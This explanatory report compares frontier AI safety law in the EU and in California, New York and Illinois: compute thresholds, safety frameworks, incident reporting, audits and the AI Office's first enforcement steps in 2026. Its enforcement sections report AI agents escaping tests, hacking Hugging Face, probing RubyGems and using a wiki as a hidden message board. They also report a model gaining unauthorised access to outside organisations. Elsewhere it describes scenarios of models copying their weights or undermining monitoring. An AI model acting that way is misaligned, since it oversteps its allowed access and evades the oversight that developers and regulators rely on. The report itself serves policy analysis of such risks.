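# Frontier AI safety regulation in the United States and European Union since 2025, and why voluntary commitments may fail under competition

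## What is frontier AI safety regulation, and when is a rule binding?

Frontier AI safety regulation consists of rules that aim to stop the most capable general-purpose AI models from causing mass casualties or other very large harm. The rules apply to the companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They focus on weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. Rules on other AI problems, such as biased hiring software, are a separate subject.

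At the start of 2023 neither the United States nor the European Union had a law of this kind. By December 2026 the EU and California had laws in force, and New York and Illinois had passed laws that take effect in January 2027. Many safety rules are still promises that companies wrote for themselves and can withdraw. People disagree about whether companies will keep such promises while competing with each other, and that debate is hard to follow without knowing which rules are promises and which are law.

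### Models, developers and risks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers mostly use a training compute threshold, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training above which a law applies. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a model belongs in its strictest class of general-purpose models (European Commission, *Article 51*). A computer that performed a billion billion operations a second would need about four months to reach the EU threshold and about three years to reach California's.

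Compute is a rough guide to danger, since a better training method can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, criticised thresholds based on training compute alone. The EU can correct a poorly set threshold more easily than California can. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as covered, and it must change the threshold when technical progress requires it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can also exempt a model above the threshold, according to a summary of the laws by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In California, a state department only recommends changes, which the legislature has to enact, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

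A frontier developer is a company that trains a frontier model. California imposes most of its duties only on large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

The US state laws aim at catastrophic risk. In SB 53 this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a short list of dangers:

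- **Weapons.** The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, for example, guide someone with little laboratory training past the steps at which growing a pathogen usually fails. Information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form does not count, so what matters is how much the model adds.
- **Cyberattack and other crimes.** The model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight. Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company released only to selected users in April 2026, gives an idea of the skill involved. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, cites its reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems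 on its own. An attack that a human hacker directs closely with such a model's help would seem to fall outside the Californian wording.
- **Loss of control.** The model evades the control of its developer or user. It might copy its own weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, to a computer that the developer cannot reach.

The AI Act uses a different term, systemic risk, and does not set a number of deaths or a dollar figure for it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an online edition of that part of the Act, defines systemic risk as a risk arising from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and have a significant effect on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The EU's list of dangers includes the three dangers above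 and adds harmful manipulation. A model that swayed millions of voters by deception could therefore pose a systemic risk under the AI Act without posing a catastrophic risk under California law.

### Four degrees of bindingness

This report calls a rule binding if a public authority can enforce it with a penalty or a court order. There are several steps between a company's private intentions and a binding rule, and one example shows how they differ. A developer has trained a new model and is about to release it. Should it first test whether the model helps people make biological weapons, and what result would be bad enough to hold the model back?

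One common test is a human uplift study. Researchers give two groups of people the same task, such as planning how to make a dangerous pathogen. One group can use the model, while the other has only ordinary resources such as a search engine. The gap between their scores is the model's "uplift". Somebody has to decide whether to run the study, how much effort to put into drawing out the model's capabilities, and how much uplift is too much.

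Under a **private policy**, the developer's managers write an internal rule to run the study and release the model only if the uplift is small. They decide what "small" means, and they can waive the rule even the night before the launch. Outsiders learn of a breach only if an employee speaks up, and no authority can act on it.

A developer makes **a public promise** when it puts the same rule on its website or signs a joint pledge. The UK government encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted in November 2023, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Twenty companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general), a set of voluntary commitments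 signed by six US companies, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83*. Basu (2026) summarizes part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The developer still decides how much uplift is too much, but outsiders can now compare its conduct with its words, so it can lose customers, staff or political favour if it breaks its commitment. A breach may also have legal consequences. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary standards already carry force through negligence law, because American courts ask what a reasonable company would have done and may look to such standards to decide. But negligence law applies only after someone has suffered harm and sued, so no authority can use it to make the developer run the study before release.

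**A law can hold a developer to its own policy**, as SB 53 does. It requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, which states what dangers the developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The law lists topics the framework must cover, including the developer's capability thresholds and its use of outside testers, but the developer decides what the framework says about each. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the July 2025 version, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these plans.

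If the framework commits the developer to an uplift study for every new model and the developer skips one, only the state Attorney General can sue, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer may rewrite the framework to tolerate more uplift. It then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and from then on the state can enforce only the looser rule. A vague framework is also harder to breach than a precise one. New York and Illinois have adopted the same basic design.

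**A law can set the standard itself.** In its pure form, such a law would name the test and the highest acceptable score, and a regulator would check the result. No US or EU law does this for biological weapons, though the EU's AI Act comes closest. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and to assess and mitigate the risks. Developers cannot amend these requirements the way they can amend their own frameworks.

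Those words are very general. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) provides the detail and sets out one way to comply. A developer that signs the Code defines its own measurable tiers of risk, adds a safety margin, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. It goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable in its own analysis, and it sends its reasons to the AI Office before the model reaches the market. In the example, the developer proposes how much uplift is too much, and the AI Office can disagree.

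Developers must meet the legal duties that the Code covers whether or not they sign it. A developer that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, and signing does not conclusively prove compliance either. If a developer released a model without adequate testing, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could also request safety measures or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, under the powers listed in the European Commission's *Article 93*.

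How binding a rule is also depends on when it can be enforced. The EU's duties for frontier models have applied since 2 August 2025, but no authority could enforce them for the first year. IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, explains that the AI Office can enforce them only from 2 August 2026 for new models and from 2 August 2027 for models already on the market.

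### Duties to disclose, to follow a procedure and to reach a result

How firmly a rule binds is separate from how much it requires. There may be no way to enforce a strict promise, and a law that can be enforced may require little more than paperwork.

A duty to disclose requires the developer to give information to the public or an authority. A large frontier developer that releases a new model in California must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that found substantial uplift in its study, published an accurate summary and released the model anyway would have fully met this duty. The disclosure may still help, since customers, journalists and legislators can react to it.

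A duty to follow a procedure requires a developer to take certain steps, such as running an evaluation before release or reviewing its safety framework once a year. A developer can comply with such a duty and still release a model after the evaluation finds a problem. Illinois's SB 315, for example, will require an annual independent audit from 2028, and METR points out that the auditor will check whether the developer followed the required processes, "but not whether the models are safe".

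Only a duty to reach a safety result can make the release itself unlawful. The AI Act contains two such duties, to mitigate systemic risks and to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, and the Code adds a rule against proceeding while the risk is unacceptable. These duties demand the most and are the hardest to enforce. A regulator can prove that a report is missing much more easily than that a risk was too high, because the science of measuring such risks is young.

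A developer can also create a result duty for itself. Some developers have made if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a specific safeguard or to stop if a model reaches a specific capability. Once a developer includes such a promise in its framework under SB 53, California can penalise the developer for breaking it while it remains in the framework.

### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

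CSIS and METR give most of these dates; *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) dates the AI Act's entry into force.

- **November 2023:** The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit.
- **May 2024:** Twenty companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- **1 August 2024:** The EU AI Act enters into force.
- **September 2024:** Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53.
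- **July–August 2025:** Experts deliver the EU Code of Practice (10 July); duties on general-purpose models start to apply (2 August).
- **29 September 2025:** California enacts SB 53, effective 1 January 2026.
- **December 2025:** New York's governor signs the RAISE Act; a presidential order sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws.
- **June 2026:** A presidential order creates a voluntary scheme for government access to models before release.
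- **2 August 2026:** The AI Office gains the power to enforce the EU duties.
- **September–December 2026:** Six companies sign the White House Accord, then agree to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports.

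## What does EU law require of frontier developers?

Under the AI Act, frontier developers' main safety duties are to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Most of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice.

### Which models the duties cover

The AI Act sets duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for those with systemic risk. According to the law firm Steptoe, the AI Office treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Article 53, as published online by the European Commission, requires developers of these models to draw up technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that release a model openly,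 including its weights, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk.

Under Article 51, the further duties apply only to models with "high-impact capabilities", which Steptoe describes as equal to or greater than those of the leading models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if it crosses the 10^25 threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. Since companies plan large training runs months ahead, the notice will often be due before training ends.

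The developer can argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, for example because an inefficient training method left it far behind the leading models. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designation, which include benchmark results, the size of the model and the number of users. A developer that used little compute to train a highly capable model, by having it imitate a larger one, could therefore still come under the stricter rules.

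### The wording of Article 55

Article 55 contains the four safety duties. In the text reproduced on the website RGPD, the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks covers risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. The word "development" is important in the dispute over internal testing. The security duty covers both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

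A developer must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's definition, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), lists four kinds of outcome: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition refers to AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, and does not specifically address the models inside them. DLA Piper notes that many of its terms are vague or undefined.

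### One model's path through the Code of Practice

The Code's Safety and Security chapter turns these sentences into a sequence of steps. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which had to decide whether to test its model's ability to help with biological weapons, has signed the Code and is planning its largest training run so far.

The developer first needs a safety framework. Under the chapter that Samwald and colleagues drafted, it must have one in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework sets out risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. For example, a model might reach one tier if it lets untrained people plan the production of a pathogen about as well as a specialist. The framework also states which safeguards apply at each tier and when the developer expects a model to pass the highest tier its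 models have reached so far. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

During training, the developer runs quick tests at points it has fixed in advance, such as when training has used a certain amount of compute. Before release, it carries out a full risk assessment. It must examine the four dangers on the EU's list, including weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation, and search for others. For each danger, it describes how harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

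The developer in the example must therefore test for biological risk, but it does not have to run an uplift study, because the Code also lists other methods, such as question sets and adversarial testing. Whatever method it picks, its testers must try to draw out as much capability as someone trying to misuse the model realistically could. Refusing dangerous questions is not enough for a model to pass if users can easily get around the refusals.

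Independent outside evaluators must then test the model too. The Code lets a developer skip this step if it shows that the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter, since few organisations can test for biological weapons risk. After release, the developer must give some independent researchers free access to the model so that they can keep looking for problems.

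The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the results with its own risk tiers, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may fail. If the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards, limit or delay the release, or withdraw the model, and then assess the risk again. The rule covers further development and internal use as well as release, so a developer could have to stop training a model it has not yet released.

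The developer records all this in a Model Report, which it must send to the AI Office before placing the model on the market. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy, the report covers the model's characteristics and how the developer assessed and mitigated its risks. The report must also include the developer's reasons for going ahead. A developer acting in good faith may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later.

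The AI Office can challenge the developer's judgment that the risk is acceptable, but it does not license models, and neither the Act nor the Code makes the developer wait for a reply before releasing one. If the Office disagreed, it would have to act after the launch, using its powers to evaluate the model and demand changes. The public sees less than the Office does because the Act protects trade secrets in what developers submit, and the Code requires them to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risks.

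Once the model is in use, the Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines for a first report. The examples are illustrations.

| What the model led to | First report due within | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | An AI agent disables a regional power grid |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Thieves copy the model's weights |
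| A death | 10 days | A user dies after following the model's instructions |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | An agent destroys a hospital's patient records |

The reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The developer must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) comparison of reporting rules. It must also check media reports and research for incidents it has missed, and give users a way to report them. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, describes Commission guidance that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

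The five-day deadline covers cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code still leaves open.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

The Act's duties apply whether or not a company has signed the Code, so a company that left the Code would lose only a convenient way to show that it complies. By contrast, a company that withdraws from the Seoul commitments or the White House Accord has no further obligation under that pledge.

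Following the Code gives less legal protection than following a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Article 53 grants a "presumption of conformity" to developers that comply with such a standard. Until one exists, developers may "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can decide that a signatory has not complied. Signing still helps, because the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

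Most leading Western developers signed the Code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. Meta did not sign and argued that the Code went further than the Act.

Articles 53 and 55 require non-signatories to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", but the Act does not define "adequate". The Commission suggested in its July 2025 guidelines that a non-signatory could compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. It also warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information and model access. The Code is thus a benchmark even for companies that rejected it, such as Meta, though they could in principle persuade the Commission that a quite different method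 works just as well.

### A year of duties without fines

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate developers, order corrections or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A developer that released a new frontier model in the autumn of 2025 without evaluating it would have broken EU law, but the Commission had no power to penalise it. The Commission also promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes supervision in that period as very cooperative.

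On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained four powers, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, matches to articles of the Act:

- **Information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand documents and answers.
- **Evaluation (Article 92).** It can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can demand access for that purpose. On 20 July 2026 it adopted detailed rules on such evaluations, including access through a model's programming interface, according to the law firm Sorainen.
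- **Measures (Article 93).** Before it orders a safeguard, a market restriction or a recall, it will usually talk to the developer, and it can make any promises that the developer offers in those talks legally binding.
- **Fines (Article 101).** Of the two alternative maximums, €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, the first matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For one with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

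A developer can also be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, so it cannot safely obstruct an inquiry to hide a worse offence. The Commission's power to make a developer's promises binding is also unusual. If a developer promised during the talks to disconnect its test models from the internet, the Commission could make that promise binding and penalise the developer for reconnecting them. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that postponed other parts of the AI Act, did not change when these powers take effect.

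The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. Pisonero Hernández, writing for the news agency Agence Europe, gave a similar figure of 40 people working on AI safety, out of 140 in the whole office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A small team can read Model Reports and send questionnaires, but it would struggle to run its own evaluations of several developers' models at once, especially when those developers release new ones every few months.

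### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. More than 30 companies received them, and the questions covered either safety and security or copyright and transparency. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. According to Cornelißen, most of the requests went to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. Mätzler reports that the AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

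In September, attention moved to incident reports. OpenAI had told the AI Office about its most serious known incident, in which its AI agents escaped a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Two incidents from May then became public.

In one incident, OpenAI agents used a German-language wiki as an improvised message board. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported this. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirming on 7 September that the Commission had received a report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Regnier declined to say when the report had arrived.

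The other incident involved RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers revealed on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it and tried, among other things, to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. The Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report.

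It is less clear that OpenAI had to file one. Euractiv suggests that the company may read "serious incident" narrowly, and the wording of the Act gives it some room to do so. An agent that breaks into a system but does little damage may not cause any of the four outcomes in the definition, even if the developer lost control of it completely. The Code does not close this gap. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that it has no deadline for an event like the one on the wiki. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Regulators need to hear about near misses to get early warning of loss of control, and a definition based on harm is poorly suited to capturing them.

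The Commission's language became sharper on 11 September, when Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Such tests can be voluntary, since Anthropic had offered ENISA access to a Mythos model before the Commission's powers took effect.

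In October the AI Office sent formal requests to the two companies because it judged the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as related in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The inquiry concerns the Hugging Face hack and a set of tests in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies in public, but said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. She said one question was whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

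Bloomberg then reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no fine or market restriction against any frontier developer.

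Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and so far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who calls information requests a necessary first step but says they cannot enforce the Act alone. OpenAI's three incidents all happened before 2 August 2026, while the duties applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. To fine the company, the Commission may have to show that a failure, such as weak containment or a missing report, continued after that date.

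### Does the research exemption cover internal testing?

The incidents have also exposed a disagreement about what the Act covers. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market. Article 3(63), which defines general-purpose models, also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Because the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests, some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover them.

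The structure of the Act supports this reading. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market. Several of the Commission's strongest powers, such as recalling or withdrawing a model, also make sense only after that point. Gori sees no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing.

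The Commission disagrees and told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Article 55 gives this view some support by naming "development" as a source of systemic risk. So does a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, under which models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals guide interpretation but cannot override an article, and the exemption in Article 2(8) is explicit.

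That exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. This definition seems to describe something a developer does deliberately. An agent that breaks into another company's servers has acted outside the laboratory, but OpenAI could argue that it intended to run a laboratory test and that the agent got out of the test environment.

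The exemption covers only the period before a model reaches the market, so it offers little protection if the model that escaped was already on sale in the EU. If the developer released the model later, the Commission could ask whether the developer properly considered the escape in its risk assessment for that release. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators could check whether the two companies kept their commitments under the Code to reassess risks and add safeguards after a serious incident.

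The hardest case is a model that a developer never releases. On the narrow reading, the developer could run its most capable system internally for months, connected to the internet, with no duty under the Act to assess or report the danger. Market restrictions would not help much either because, as Pandit notes, a developer can respond that it has shut the model down and moved on to another. He would like regulators to specify requirements that apply earlier, such as limits on internet access until the developer has fixed a safety problem. If the Commission fines either company, the EU courts might have to decide how far the exemption extends.

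## What do the US state laws require of frontier developers?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI safety. California's SB 53 came first, and the other two repeat most of its definitions and duties, often word for word. Only SB 53 is in force so far, since 1 January 2026. A few days after Governor Newsom signed it, the law firm DLA Piper predicted in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) that it would probably be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the country. Most of its duties require developers to write down what they do about catastrophic risk and tell the public or the state about it.

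### Who must comply with SB 53

A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so some duties can apply before the model is finished. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million. The statute, which AGORA reproduces, divides the main duties as follows.

| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
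| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | At all times, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish basic facts about a new model | All frontier developers | By the time of release |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for the model | Large frontier developers | By the time of release |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
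| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | All frontier developers | At all times |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | Large frontier developers | At all times |

Under California's SB 53, a start-up that trained a frontier model and had only $50 million in sales last year must report serious incidents but needs no safety framework, even if it has raised billions from investors. It would face no fine under SB 53 for failing to report, because the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. The Attorney General might still be able to take action against it under California's general ban on unlawful business practices, because SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws.

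SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, and it does not count risks from lawful federal activity as catastrophic risks. Some of a developer's work for the military could therefore fall outside the law.

### How a developer's own framework becomes enforceable

The safety framework must cover ten topics. They include how the developer sets its capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, and how it uses outside experts to test both. They also include the developer's internal governance, its response to incidents, and its protection of unreleased model weights. The framework must address risks from the developer's own use of its models as well, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

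SB 53 only requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. A sentence such as "we consult outside experts where appropriate" might meet this requirement for outside testing, and it would be almost impossible to breach.

A precise commitment has more legal force. If the developer in the earlier example promised an uplift study and skipped it, the Attorney General can sue the company for not following its own framework, without having to prove that the model was dangerous or that anyone was harmed. If the developer also told the public that it had followed its framework, it may have committed another violation, because the ban on misleading statements also covers statements about compliance.

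Under SB 53, a developer has 30 days after changing its framework to publish and justify the change. It could therefore loosen its framework on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain the change four weeks later. No authority has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for a good justification. It also does not specify which version applies in the meantime. A court might hold the developer to the version on its website, since the duty is to follow a framework that it publishes, but nobody has tested this. The law does prevent a developer from quietly dropping the study while still promising one on its website.

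*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that California lets companies design their own risk management because they have most of the technical expertise. The companies disclose the evidence for their approach, and public bodies check what they say. The report notes that California still has to make several choices in implementing the law, including how detailed the frameworks must be. If it accepts vague frameworks, officials will have little to check.

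### Reports on new models and on internal use

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card, the technical report that many developers already publish with a new model, can serve as the transparency report.

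The developer may publish the report when it releases the model, so nobody outside the company has to see the report beforehand. The developer may also remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

A developer that keeps a model for its own staff does not have to publish a report, because SB 53 counts a model as released only when third parties can use it, and access given mainly for evaluation does not count. Such a model can still be dangerous. For example, an AI agent that writes much of the developer's code could weaken the software that monitors it before anyone outside the company knows the model exists.

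SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, every three months, of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the Office in writing. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's public records law. How much the Office learns from them depends on how thoroughly the developer examines its internal use, which SB 53 leaves to the developer's framework.

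### What counts as a critical safety incident

Frontier developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
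- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Most incidents on this list are reportable only after someone has been harmed. California requires developers to report stolen model weights under its theft category only if the theft leads to injury or death, whereas the EU's Code of Practice requires a report within five days even if the thieves have done nothing with the weights. An AI agent that copied itself to a rented server and then sat idle might not be reportable in California either, unless it had deceived its developer in the process.

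The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports. From 2027 the Office will publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and the narrow definition gives them reason for concern.

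### Protection for employees who report dangers

The state inspects little itself, so it depends on employees to report breaches. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. For example, a member of the biological testing team could tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager that the developer had skipped its uplift study, and the developer could not punish her or silence her with a confidentiality agreement. She needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk.

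If the developer dismissed her and she sued, she would only have to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The court can also order interim relief while the case continues and make the company pay her legal fees. Employees can bring these cases themselves, so enforcement of this part of SB 53 does not depend on the Attorney General. This part also covers smaller frontier developers.

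The protection also does not cover disclosures to journalists. An engineer on another team who noticed the missing study would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact.

Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give anyone who makes a report monthly updates and inform their officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses.

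### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor first signed it on 19 December 2025, and the legislature then revised it under an agreement with her, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. That law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties do not begin until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

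**Faster incident reports.** New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of the 15 days allowed by SB 53. The 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so the developer cannot wait for a full internal investigation before reporting. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed use the same four kinds of incident as SB 53, so regulators will hear sooner about the same narrow set of events.

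New York requires a more detailed framework, which must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten topics. The promise to consult outside experts "where appropriate" would look weak against that wording. The Act does not define "in detail", but it provides for further rules that could define it. The Act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to run the law, and large developers pay for it. A large developer may not develop, release or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement with this office naming its main owners and contacts. The office does not judge a model's safety before accepting the filing.

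**Yearly audits.** Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Under the version in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires an auditor with experience in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor, who can see the unredacted documents, reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, where it has deviated, and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

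An audit of this kind could reveal that a developer skipped an uplift study. But the auditor would not have to judge whether the developer's own threshold for uplift was reasonable, so the audit would reveal less if the developer ran the study, found substantial uplift, and released the model because the result was below that threshold.

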